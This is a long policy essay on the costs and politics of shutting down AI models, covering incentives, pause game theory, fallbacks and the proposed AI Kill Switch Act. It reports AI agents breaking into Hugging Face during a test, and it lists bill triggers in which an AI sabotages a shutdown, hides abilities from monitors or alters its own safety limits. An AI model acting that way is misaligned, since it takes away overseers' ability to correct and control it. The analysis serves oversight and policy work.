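Congress took until December 2024 to authorize the missing $3.08 billion. That is about 0.01% of what the country produces in a year, so the delay can't have been because the country was unable to afford it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the program, borrowed the money in March 2025 and repaid it in 2026 from a sale of radio frequencies.

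With full funding, most operators had until May 8, 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counts 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete by mid-June. Most of the remaining operators got extensions. About 35% of those that sent the latest updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share in the previous report, partly because so many buyers were competing for it. Others were short of workers, lost time to bad weather or were waiting for permits to work on federal land. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reports further extensions that September.

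Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and gave operators seven years to remove what they had, at an expected cost of £2 billion, according to The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027*. In 2022, the government made the end-2027 deadline legally binding on 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*). But it postponed the deadline for the network core, the central systems that direct traffic, from January to December 2023. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports that BT's chief executive had warned that moving too fast could cause outages. According to EU Reporter, only a few operators had raised this problem, and the government still expected most to meet the original date.

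The work has since gone more slowly than expected. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) cites one industry specialist who blames the swap-out for London's poor 5G service. *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment* (Legree, 2026) reports that two of Canada's largest operators, Bell and Telus, would not commit to the original removal deadline as of December 2026.

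The European Union is considering a similar removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Huang (2026) reports in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, puts the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times what the European Commission has suggested. Operators have an obvious reason to estimate high, as Germany's big gas users did in 2022.

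These governments acted without waiting for a disaster, which suggests that officials will sometimes accept a certain cost to avoid an uncertain danger. But they left the suspect equipment running for years. An AI model should be much quicker to replace, since installing one doesn't require workers to visit each site. The phone networks are a better guide to how long it would take to replace a distrusted maker's chips in data centers.

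### The slow exit from fossil fuels

In 1965 scientific advisers warned US President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels could change the climate. Governments signed a treaty on the problem in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%, and these fuels still supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy.

One reason is that the people who would lose from a phase-out each lose a lot, while the gains are spread thinly across many people. Suppose closing some mines costs 5,000 miners $50,000 a year each, or $250 million, and saves 100 million other people $5 each in damage, or $500 million. The closure is worthwhile, but the miners are far more likely to protest against it than the others are to campaign for it. Governments can pay such groups to give way. Germany promised its coal regions up to €40 billion when it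 decided to stop burning coal by 2038. That is up to about €2 million for each of the roughly 20,000 jobs in the mines and power plants for lignite, its main domestic coal, although most of the money is for new industries and infrastructure.

Ordinary users resist too. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel taxes after weeks of protests. Many of the protesters had no way to get to work except by car.

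Cheap substitutes weaken both kinds of resistance. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024, because gas and wind could replace coal and a carbon tax made it expensive. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. There is still no comparably cheap way to make steel or fly across an ocean without fossil fuels, and progress there has been much slower.

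### What separates these from the accepted stops

| What was to stop | Who resisted | Cost | What could replace it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US financial companies, 2008 | Lenders, and officials who feared a chain reaction | Rescues included $85 billion for AIG and $125 billion for nine banks | Nothing ready in time | Lehman failed, and officials rescued most of the others |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks | Operators that couldn't afford to replace it | $4.98 billion, from public funds | Other makers' equipment, after long waits | 42% of projects complete by June 2026 |
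| Huawei equipment in British 5G networks | Some operators, which feared outages | £2 billion expected | Other makers' equipment | Due to end in 2027 |
| Fossil fuels | Producers, their workers and many users | Spread over decades, with no agreed figure | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and flying | Still about four fifths of the world's energy |

Timing seems to explain these decisions better than any other factor. In the spring of 2020, people could expect deaths within weeks if shops and schools stayed open. In September 2008, they could expect losses within days if AIG failed, whereas reckless lending encouraged by a rescue would take years to do harm. In both cases officials acted to avoid the loss that would come first. Nobody could say when the risk from Huawei would lead to harm, so Britain set a seven-year timetable for removing its equipment. Miners lose their wages in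 the month a mine closes, while climate change does its harm over generations.

The lack of a substitute matters less consistently. It helps explain the bank rescues and the slow progress on steel, but Japan closed its reactors even though imported fuel was very expensive, and lockdowns closed restaurants to diners even though most had no good substitute for that business. People will evidently go without something for a while if they are frightened enough.

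A handful of officials made the decisions in the 2008 financial crisis, so the number of parties who had to agree can't explain the outcome. That number matters a great deal for the climate, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Many governments can still agree when a substitute is affordable. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996.

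### Which group a dangerous AI model would resemble

Shutting down a single AI model that has good rivals looks most like the earlier stops that people accepted. One company can switch the model off within hours, and its customers can move to a rival, as airlines moved to other aircraft when regulators grounded one type. People are especially likely to accept such a stop after an accident that everyone has seen.

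If officials distrust a provider but can't point to any harm, they may set a deadline for removing its models and later extend it, as happened with Huawei's equipment. The Pentagon's removal of Claude followed roughly this pattern, though over months instead of years. That approach is suitable when officials fear future sabotage, but not in an emergency.

The comparison with banks is strongest when thousands of companies run one provider's models and the danger appears suddenly. Bernanke said nobody knew how much each bank stood to lose if AIG failed. Officials might know as little about who relies on a model, since most British financial firms don't claim to understand in depth the outside AI they use. A flaw in one model could also cast doubt on others trained in the same way, as Lehman's collapse cast doubt on other investment banks.

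A bank run grows because the first people to withdraw get their money and the last may not. Customers of an AI model have a similar reason to leave early only if rival providers have too little computing power for everyone. In that case, a rumor of a shutdown could start a rush for the remaining capacity.

Stopping all frontier models to prevent a gradual harm would be more like giving up fossil fuels. Rival countries would have to agree, the best substitutes would be gone, and AI companies and their investors would have billions of dollars at stake. It might still be easier, because only a few companies make frontier models, while billions of people burn fuel. The comparison also fits poorly if the danger is a sudden catastrophe, because governments could act on that much faster than they have on gradual warming.

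The comparison therefore depends on how much is shut down and how fast the danger develops, and a government may face more than one kind of case in a row. If it switched off a model that hospitals relied on and patients died, it might reverse itself as quickly as Geithner did and leave the next model running, even if that one were more dangerous.

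## Who decides on a shutdown and who pays for it

A shutdown can benefit society overall and still leave the company that carries it out worse off. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm, and withdrawing it for a month would halve that chance. The withdrawal would cost the provider $3 billion and its customers $7 billion, but it would avoid $50 billion of harm on average, for a net benefit to the world of $40 billion.

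The provider's shareholders would lose money on the shutdown. If the company is worth $500 billion, a disaster can cost them no more than that as shareholders, because they aren't liable for its debts. Halving a 1% risk of that loss is worth $2.5 billion to them, less than the $3 billion the shutdown costs. The shutdown is worth its cost to the world if the risk is above 0.2%, but to the shareholders only if it is above 1.2%. At a 1% risk, a provider that considered only its shareholders would leave the model running.

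### The provider

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who said that stopping a model could be as simple as unplugging a cable, doubts that companies would want to do it. He told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position.

A company that shuts down its model can continue to lose business to competitors after the shutdown ends. A bank that has moved its assistant to a rival's model and tested it has little reason to move back, and other customers may wonder when the next interruption will come. Anyone the model has already harmed can also cite the withdrawal in court as a sign that the company knew of a danger.

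The people who run a provider also have reasons to stop that don't appear in its accounts. A disaster could kill them and their families. They also have to keep their staff. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit tells other companies which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies soon become much more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, but skilled researchers are scarce enough to make his claim believable.

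Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley pointed out to Hall that even a well-meaning executive would probably have to decide before all the facts were in. A company can make hesitation less likely by deciding in advance what to do when nobody is sure. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then changed its emergency procedure. Axios reports that when an automated monitor flags an agent as dangerous, staff now have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule seems to be meant for individual agents, which are much cheaper to stop than a model that banks and hospitals use.

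### Customers and officials

Business customers can't order a shutdown, but they can tell officials how much it would hurt them. If only one model stops, not all of them will object. A bank that relies on the model will, but a competing bank that uses another model may pick up some of its customers. Stopping all frontier models would be more expensive and also harder politically, because nearly every large company would lose something at once and have good reason to lobby together.

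Rival providers gain from a shutdown that affects only one company, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. A government that wants to stop a single provider therefore has allies, but those allies have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

An official who orders a shutdown usually doesn't pay for it directly, but may get the blame. Suppose a minister expects one unit of blame for a shutdown, and ten units for a disaster that the shutdown would have prevented. If the chance of disaster is 5%, waiting brings 0.5 units of blame on average, so the minister waits. Then a similar model causes a disaster abroad. Nobody could now claim surprise, so the blame for a second disaster rises to fifty units. Waiting now brings 2.5 units on average, so the minister orders the shutdown, even if the chance of disaster is still 5%. This may be why regulators left the Boeing 737 MAX flying after one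 crash and grounded it after two.

The same reasoning can lead officials to order a shutdown that costs far more than it is worth. After a frightening accident, a minister may care more about being seen to act than about the cost, particularly if a foreign company bears it. Officials may also stop a model for reasons other than a disaster, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude over contract terms.

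### Official positions in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, politicians and AI executives talked a good deal about kill switches, mostly about whether one should exist. President Trump said that people would "always have something to stop them". His remark was about having a way to stop AI, and it leaves open whether he would use it on a model that millions of people relied on.

Hall reported that by September 14, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had suggested making kill switches mandatory for AI systems. A company that expects to build a switch anyway loses little if the law makes its rivals build one too. A mandatory switch would not solve Vermeer's problem, because somebody would still have to decide to use it.

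Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch at about the same time. The quotation in the title ends with "created in the US", and the reasoning seems to be that Britain could switch off models on its own soil and still be exposed to everyone else's. But this reasoning wouldn't apply if the danger came from how British hospitals or power companies were using a model, because Britain could stop that use alone.

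In a speech on November 30, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. This is compatible with the September position, since Britain could reject a switch of its own and still want a joint commitment. But human control means little if nobody is willing to stop a system, and an agreement on principles would not settle who pays for a shutdown.

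### What voters have said

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centers complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes show that people will turn down AI companies' money, but they are poor evidence of how people would respond to a shutdown. Someone who votes against a data center in their town can still use a chatbot that runs in another state. The people who would have used the unbuilt data center mostly live elsewhere and don't know they have lost anything.

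Observers also disagree about how much AI mattered in that day's congressional elections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says a broad backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence partly defined the elections. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures.

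Polls show strong support for developing AI more slowly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development. In a survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Both surveys predate the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, which may have strengthened these views.

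But nobody who answered those questions about slowing AI progress had to give anything up. American users have said they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for even a month. A person can sincerely hold both views, because slower progress would not take away the chatbots people already use. A more useful poll would ask whether people would give up a model they use now, for a stated time, to avoid a stated danger.

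### Two rivals who would both rather stop

Companies that would all prefer to stop together may still keep going, because each fears stopping alone. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

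Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model that earns $8 billion a year. If both models run for a year, the danger costs each company $10 billion on average, so each has an average net loss of $2 billion. If both companies shut their models down, they earn nothing and lose nothing.

If only A shuts down its model, B wins some of A's customers and earns $12 billion. With one model still running, the danger costs each company $5 billion, so B ends the year $7 billion ahead. A earns nothing and loses another $3 billion because some customers never return, so it ends the year $8 billion down.

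| | B runs | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs** | A −$2 billion, B −$2 billion | A +$7 billion, B −$8 billion |
| **A stops** | A −$8 billion, B +$7 billion | A $0, B $0 |

If B runs, A loses $2 billion by running and $8 billion by stopping. If B stops, A gains $7 billion by running and nothing by stopping. A should therefore run whatever it expects B to do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both run and lose $2 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had stopped. Trust doesn't help, because the more certain A is that B will stop, the more it can expect to gain by running.

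Verification makes cheating less profitable. Suppose both companies agree to stop for a year, and inspectors would discover a secret restart after a tenth of the year, or about five weeks. If B cheats, it gets a tenth of the $7 billion gain. A then restarts as well, and B bears nine tenths of the $2 billion loss. Overall, B loses $1.1 billion, when it would have lost nothing by keeping its word. With these figures, cheating pays only if it goes unnoticed for more than 81 days.

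A still takes a risk by stopping, because it loses $2.6 billion if B cheats, compared with $2 billion if A had never stopped. But A should now stop if it thinks B is more than about 35% likely to stop too. Without the inspectors, A would do better to keep going even if it were certain that B would stop.

Compensation can remove the remaining risk. Without the five-week limit on cheating, a government would have to pay each company more than $7 billion to make stopping the better choice whatever its rival did, and it would still need a way to check that they had stopped. A fine of more than $7 billion for not stopping would work equally well and cost taxpayers nothing. With inspectors, the government could instead promise each company $0.7 billion if its rival cheats. Stopping would then be the better choice in every case, and if both companies stopped, the government would pay nothing.

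The figures are invented, and real competition involves more than two companies. If five agree to stop and a sixth refuses, the sixth may get the other five's customers. The problem is harder between countries, because nobody can make the United States or China pay a fine, and money may not make up for losing a military lead.

The companies' public positions fit this game fairly well. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic wants any pause to include the leading labs and a credible way to show that they have slowed. A Fudan University summary of the proposal says Anthropic's reason is that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The proposal wouldn't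 require anything of Anthropic unless its conditions were met, so the proposal alone isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that all the leading companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Some of what this requires may already exist, since Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including the research group METR, work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. People with that access might notice a secret restart well within five weeks.

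It is easier to check that a company has withdrawn a public model than that it has stopped training a new one, because any customer can see whether the model is still available. It is harder to tell whether the company still uses it internally.

Rivals might race even if neither cared about money. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that Anthropic has an 80% chance of developing advanced AI quickly without disaster, and other companies only a 60% chance. On those figures, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40% if Anthropic stopped alone, so it should carry on. But another company may believe the same about itself. If each thinks it is the more careful one, both will race believing it is right to do so, even though at least one of them is mistaken.

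### What leaders have given up so far

AI companies have already accepted some delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

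Neither step shut down a model in use. The training delay left Anthropic's current models available (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so no bank or hospital had to find a replacement. Disappointing customers who were hoping for a better product is much easier for a company than taking away one they already rely on.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay probably does much less to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though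 he thinks that is slightly too low. Most of the progress still happens because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Six weeks may therefore hurt one company in a close race while hardly slowing the technology.

Another of Anthropic's measures may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's forecasting model and finds that the wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would use the previous model, which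 is only slightly worse.

It isn't clear that any of this cost Anthropic's owners money. The company had gone public on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after Amodei's announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that caution would protect the company from regulators or lawsuits. They may also have been responding to rumors that spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. The announcement evidently didn't frighten them, but withdrawing a product that earns billions might have.

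The political scientist Dave Karpf objected to leaving such decisions to Amodei even before the delay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A short pause is easier for the leading company than for one struggling to catch up, and a pause that applies to everyone helps the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the rules, although it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

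### What "politically impossible" could mean

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", yet says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two statements are consistent only if "infeasible" refers to the whole industry, since a single company evidently can stop. People who call a shutdown politically impossible often also leave unclear whether they mean one company or the whole industry.

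People who call a shutdown impossible may mean that no leader wants one now, and that opinion can change within weeks. In January 2020, few people would have thought it possible to close most of the schools in Europe by the end of March.

They may mean that courts, lobbyists or angry voters would stop a government that tried to shut down an AI. This is hard to believe for a single model, since one order from the US government took Fable 5 away from everyone within hours. Opponents would have more time to defeat a longer shutdown, but by then the government would have had some time to examine the model.

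Shutting down all frontier models would need the agreement of countries that don't trust one another, which is the most plausible reason to think a shutdown is impossible. Lifland's group doesn't consider agreement hopeless. It wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan may not work, but nobody has tried it, so it is too early to call agreement impossible.

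Anyone who claims that a shutdown is impossible should also say what would prove them wrong. For a single model, one case would be enough. The model would need to have been on sale for at least six months and be used by hospitals or banks in urgent work. The provider or a government would have to respond to a warning by withdrawing it within days, before any visible disaster, and keep it off for at least a month while customers complained. Fable 5 was too new to qualify, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude was too slow and was done for a different reason.

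The test for all frontier models would be stricter, because leading companies in both the United States and China would have to switch off their best models at the same time and let outsiders verify that they had done so.

A model staying on is weak evidence for the claim, because the danger may have been too small to justify stopping it. Stronger evidence would be a record showing that officials judged a shutdown to be worth its cost, had the power to order it, and left the model running because they feared the reaction.

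## Ways to keep a shutdown affordable

The cost of a shutdown depends partly on what people do before it. If two hospitals rely equally on a model, the one that has practiced working without it will lose less when it stops. A good fallback matters most where AI is hardest to replace. But preparation costs money every year, even if a shutdown never happens.

### What users can prepare

A fallback is most useful if people have already tried it on real work. The hypothetical bank could do this most easily by always sending a tenth of its customers' messages to a second model. If the main model resolves 90% of messages and the second one 85%, this causes one extra failure in every 200 messages and takes up some of the engineers' time. The fallback also has to be free of the fault that caused the shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they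 share infrastructure or sources of information.

Human skill is harder to keep in reserve because it fades without use. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after noticing more mistakes in manual flying. Doctors could also practice without AI, but some patients would be worse off. Based on the detection rates at the Polish clinics, a clinic that switched off its AI for one colonoscopy in five would miss an adenoma in roughly one extra patient in every 170. Practicing on recorded videos would avoid that harm, but it may not keep skills as sharp.

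Power stations and waterworks need people who can run the equipment by hand. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, make sure the plant can keep running if the AI fails, and guard against staff losing their manual skills. The guidance is not binding, so an operator under pressure to cut costs can ignore it.

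Manual control helped Ukraine restore power in December 2015, after hackers cut off about 225,000 customers. The electricity companies got the power back on within about six hours by sending crews to substations to work the switches by hand. A company without such crews couldn't have done this, but keeping them means paying for people whom a more automated grid rarely needs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends "circuit breakers" that limit cascading failures in systems such as power grids and stock markets. It also argues that governments need to develop the technology for halting AI in advance.

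A bank that already has a contract with a second provider does not have to negotiate one in an emergency, but that provider may have no spare computing power that day. The bank can pay to reserve some. The provider would then be tempted to sell the same spare capacity to ten banks, since they would rarely all need it at once, but in a shutdown they all would. A regulator could require providers to prove that they have the capacity they have promised, though this would make reservations more expensive.

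Officials also need to know where a model is in use. A register of its users would let them warn hospitals and power companies before a shutdown, or decide which ones to move off the model first. EU financial firms already keep registers of their technology contracts, but a contract with a software vendor may not name the model inside the product. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who complains that AI agents are "running loose in our networks" and that nobody can verify who built them. Firms would have to update the register whenever a vendor changed models. Officials would also have to protect it, because a list of which power companies rely on which model would help anyone planning an attack.

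Drills show whether the preparations work. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that can survive the loss. Since March 2025, British rules have required banks and insurers to be able to keep disruption to important services, such as payments, within limits they set in advance, even in severe but plausible circumstances. Banks already plan for floods and cyberattacks, and they could also plan for losing their AI provider for a month.

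Providers and governments need practice too. ControlAI warns that a developer that spotted a serious problem in another company's AI might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. Calling the emergency number every few months would make those people easier to reach, at almost no cost. A drill with real customers costs more because it deliberately causes a small outage.

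Compensation can make users less likely to fight a shutdown, although it doesn't lower the total cost. But if the government covered all of a firm's losses, the firm would have no reason to buy a fallback. Germany's gas subsidies avoided a similar problem by basing payments on past use. A government could likewise pay each firm half of what it spent on the withdrawn model in the previous year. A firm that had spent $1 million would get $500,000 whether it stood idle or switched to a backup immediately, so it would still gain by preparing. However, spending is a rough guide to loss, since a small clinic might spend little on a model it can hardly do without.

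### Stopping in stages

Officials can start with a milder measure than switching a model off for everyone, but only if it reduces the danger they are worried about.

| Measure | Works well if | Does little if |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling (fewer or slower answers) | The harm grows with use, as in mass fraud | One answer is enough, such as a weapon design |
| Disabling a capability | The danger comes from that ability, such as running code | The model can do the same harm another way |
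| Suspending some users | A few people are misusing the model | The model itself is misbehaving |
| Moving users to an older version | The fault is new | The older version has the same fault |
| Full stop | All the copies are on servers the provider controls | Copies are running elsewhere |

Throttling a model can reduce its value to users by much less than it reduces usage. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day, half of them worth one cent each to users and half worth ten cents. If the provider halves the number of requests and users give up the least valuable ones, they lose only about 9% of the value. They lose 50% if the provider refuses requests at random. The provider therefore needs to set prices or a priority list before an emergency.

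A staged stop costs less than a sudden one but leaves some of the danger in place for longer. Suppose a model has a 0.02% chance each day of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, or about a 7% chance over a year. Stopping it at once would cost $50 billion. Stopping it in stages over ten days would cost $20 billion, because hospitals and banks would have time to move. On the first day, the provider would block the model from acting on other computers, which would remove 60% of the danger. It would then move customers to an older version and switch the model off at the end of the tenth day.

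The risk during the delay is 0.008% a day, or 0.08% over the ten days, so the expected harm is $8 billion. Including that harm, the staged stop costs $28 billion, compared with $50 billion for the immediate stop.

The staged stop is cheaper than stopping at once only if the danger is below 0.075% a day. If the model were copying itself to other computers and the danger were 0.5% a day, the staged stop would cost about $220 billion, more than four times as much as an immediate stop. A staged stop would be an especially bad choice if the model might resist, because the first restriction could warn it of the shutdown.

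Drills make staged stops useful in more emergencies. If practice let customers finish the move in two days, the expected harm during the delay would fall from $8 billion to $1.6 billion. The staged stop would then be the better choice whenever the daily risk was below 0.375%.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would write this kind of staged response into law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft is dated July 13, before the disclosure, but the break-in made the bill seem urgent.

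The sponsors also had the June order against Fable 5 in mind. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that the government had to improvise with export controls and had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes a similar argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it.

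The bill would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to require large providers to be able to suspend particular users, end all access, stop inference and shut a system down. Providers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such systems in the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from a single model, a new model such as Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025, would not be covered at first. The department could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

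The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred, outside structured testing:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
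- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires any damage, so the department could sometimes act before a disaster. But it couldn't issue an order merely because tests suggested that a disaster was likely.

On a strict reading, the bill might not have applied to either event its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents attacked another company. In the other event, in June, the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and no incident of the kinds the bill lists seems to have happened. As written, the bill also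 wouldn't affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

An order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu calls the approach "restrict first", but the bill would let officials begin with a full shutdown if they thought the incident serious enough. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The department would have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a nineteen-day shutdown like Fable 5's could easily be over before the court ruled. The bill gives customers no right to appeal.

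A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A model that earns $8 billion a year brings in about $22 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and still take in slightly more than it paid. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine. Even so, the German broadcaster DW notes that the law would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

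When writing the rules, the department would have to consider requiring providers to be able to throttle a system, disable a capability, or move dependent work to "a backup system or an earlier version". It would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it could consider backups and then not require them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses, yet the duties would fall on providers, and nothing in the bill would make a bank or hospital prepare a fallback. Even a provider that keeps an older model ready can't keep a hospital's doctors in practice at working without AI.

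As of late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. But the poll measured support for having a switch, which burdens voters very little until somebody uses it.

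### Other proposals

California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have required the developer to weigh disruption at the time of a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act instead directs officials to consider infrastructure when they write the rules. In an emergency, they would have to match the order to the incident but would have no separate duty to weigh what the shutdown would disrupt. This should help them act faster, but they could cut off a power company's AI without checking whether the company could cope without it.

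The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar mechanism that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This requirement is sensible for factory machines, but Druzin and colleagues doubt that such mechanisms would work against an AI that had escaped human control.

An amendment in Britain dealt with data centers, while other bills apply to particular models. Data centers also run ordinary software, so any power to stop one would need a register of what else runs in each.

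In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt on September 16, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill largely resolves that objection. Kennedy's bill would let companies decide whether to use the switch, so it wouldn't help if a company expected to lose more from a shutdown than it would gain.

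Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on September 24. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could help with registers if they made it easier to tell whose agent was doing what. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban on systems that don't yet exist is the least disruptive kind of stop in one respect, because it would not take away anything a hospital uses today.

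### Objections to preparing

Fallbacks decay when nobody uses them. Passwords expire, a bank changes its database, and the clerks who knew the old procedure retire. Two years after a successful test, the plan may no longer work. Constantly using the fallback prevents this for a chatbot, but a hospital can't keep using a less accurate scan reader just to maintain it as a fallback. The hospital has to rely on occasional drills and accept a somewhat less reliable fallback.

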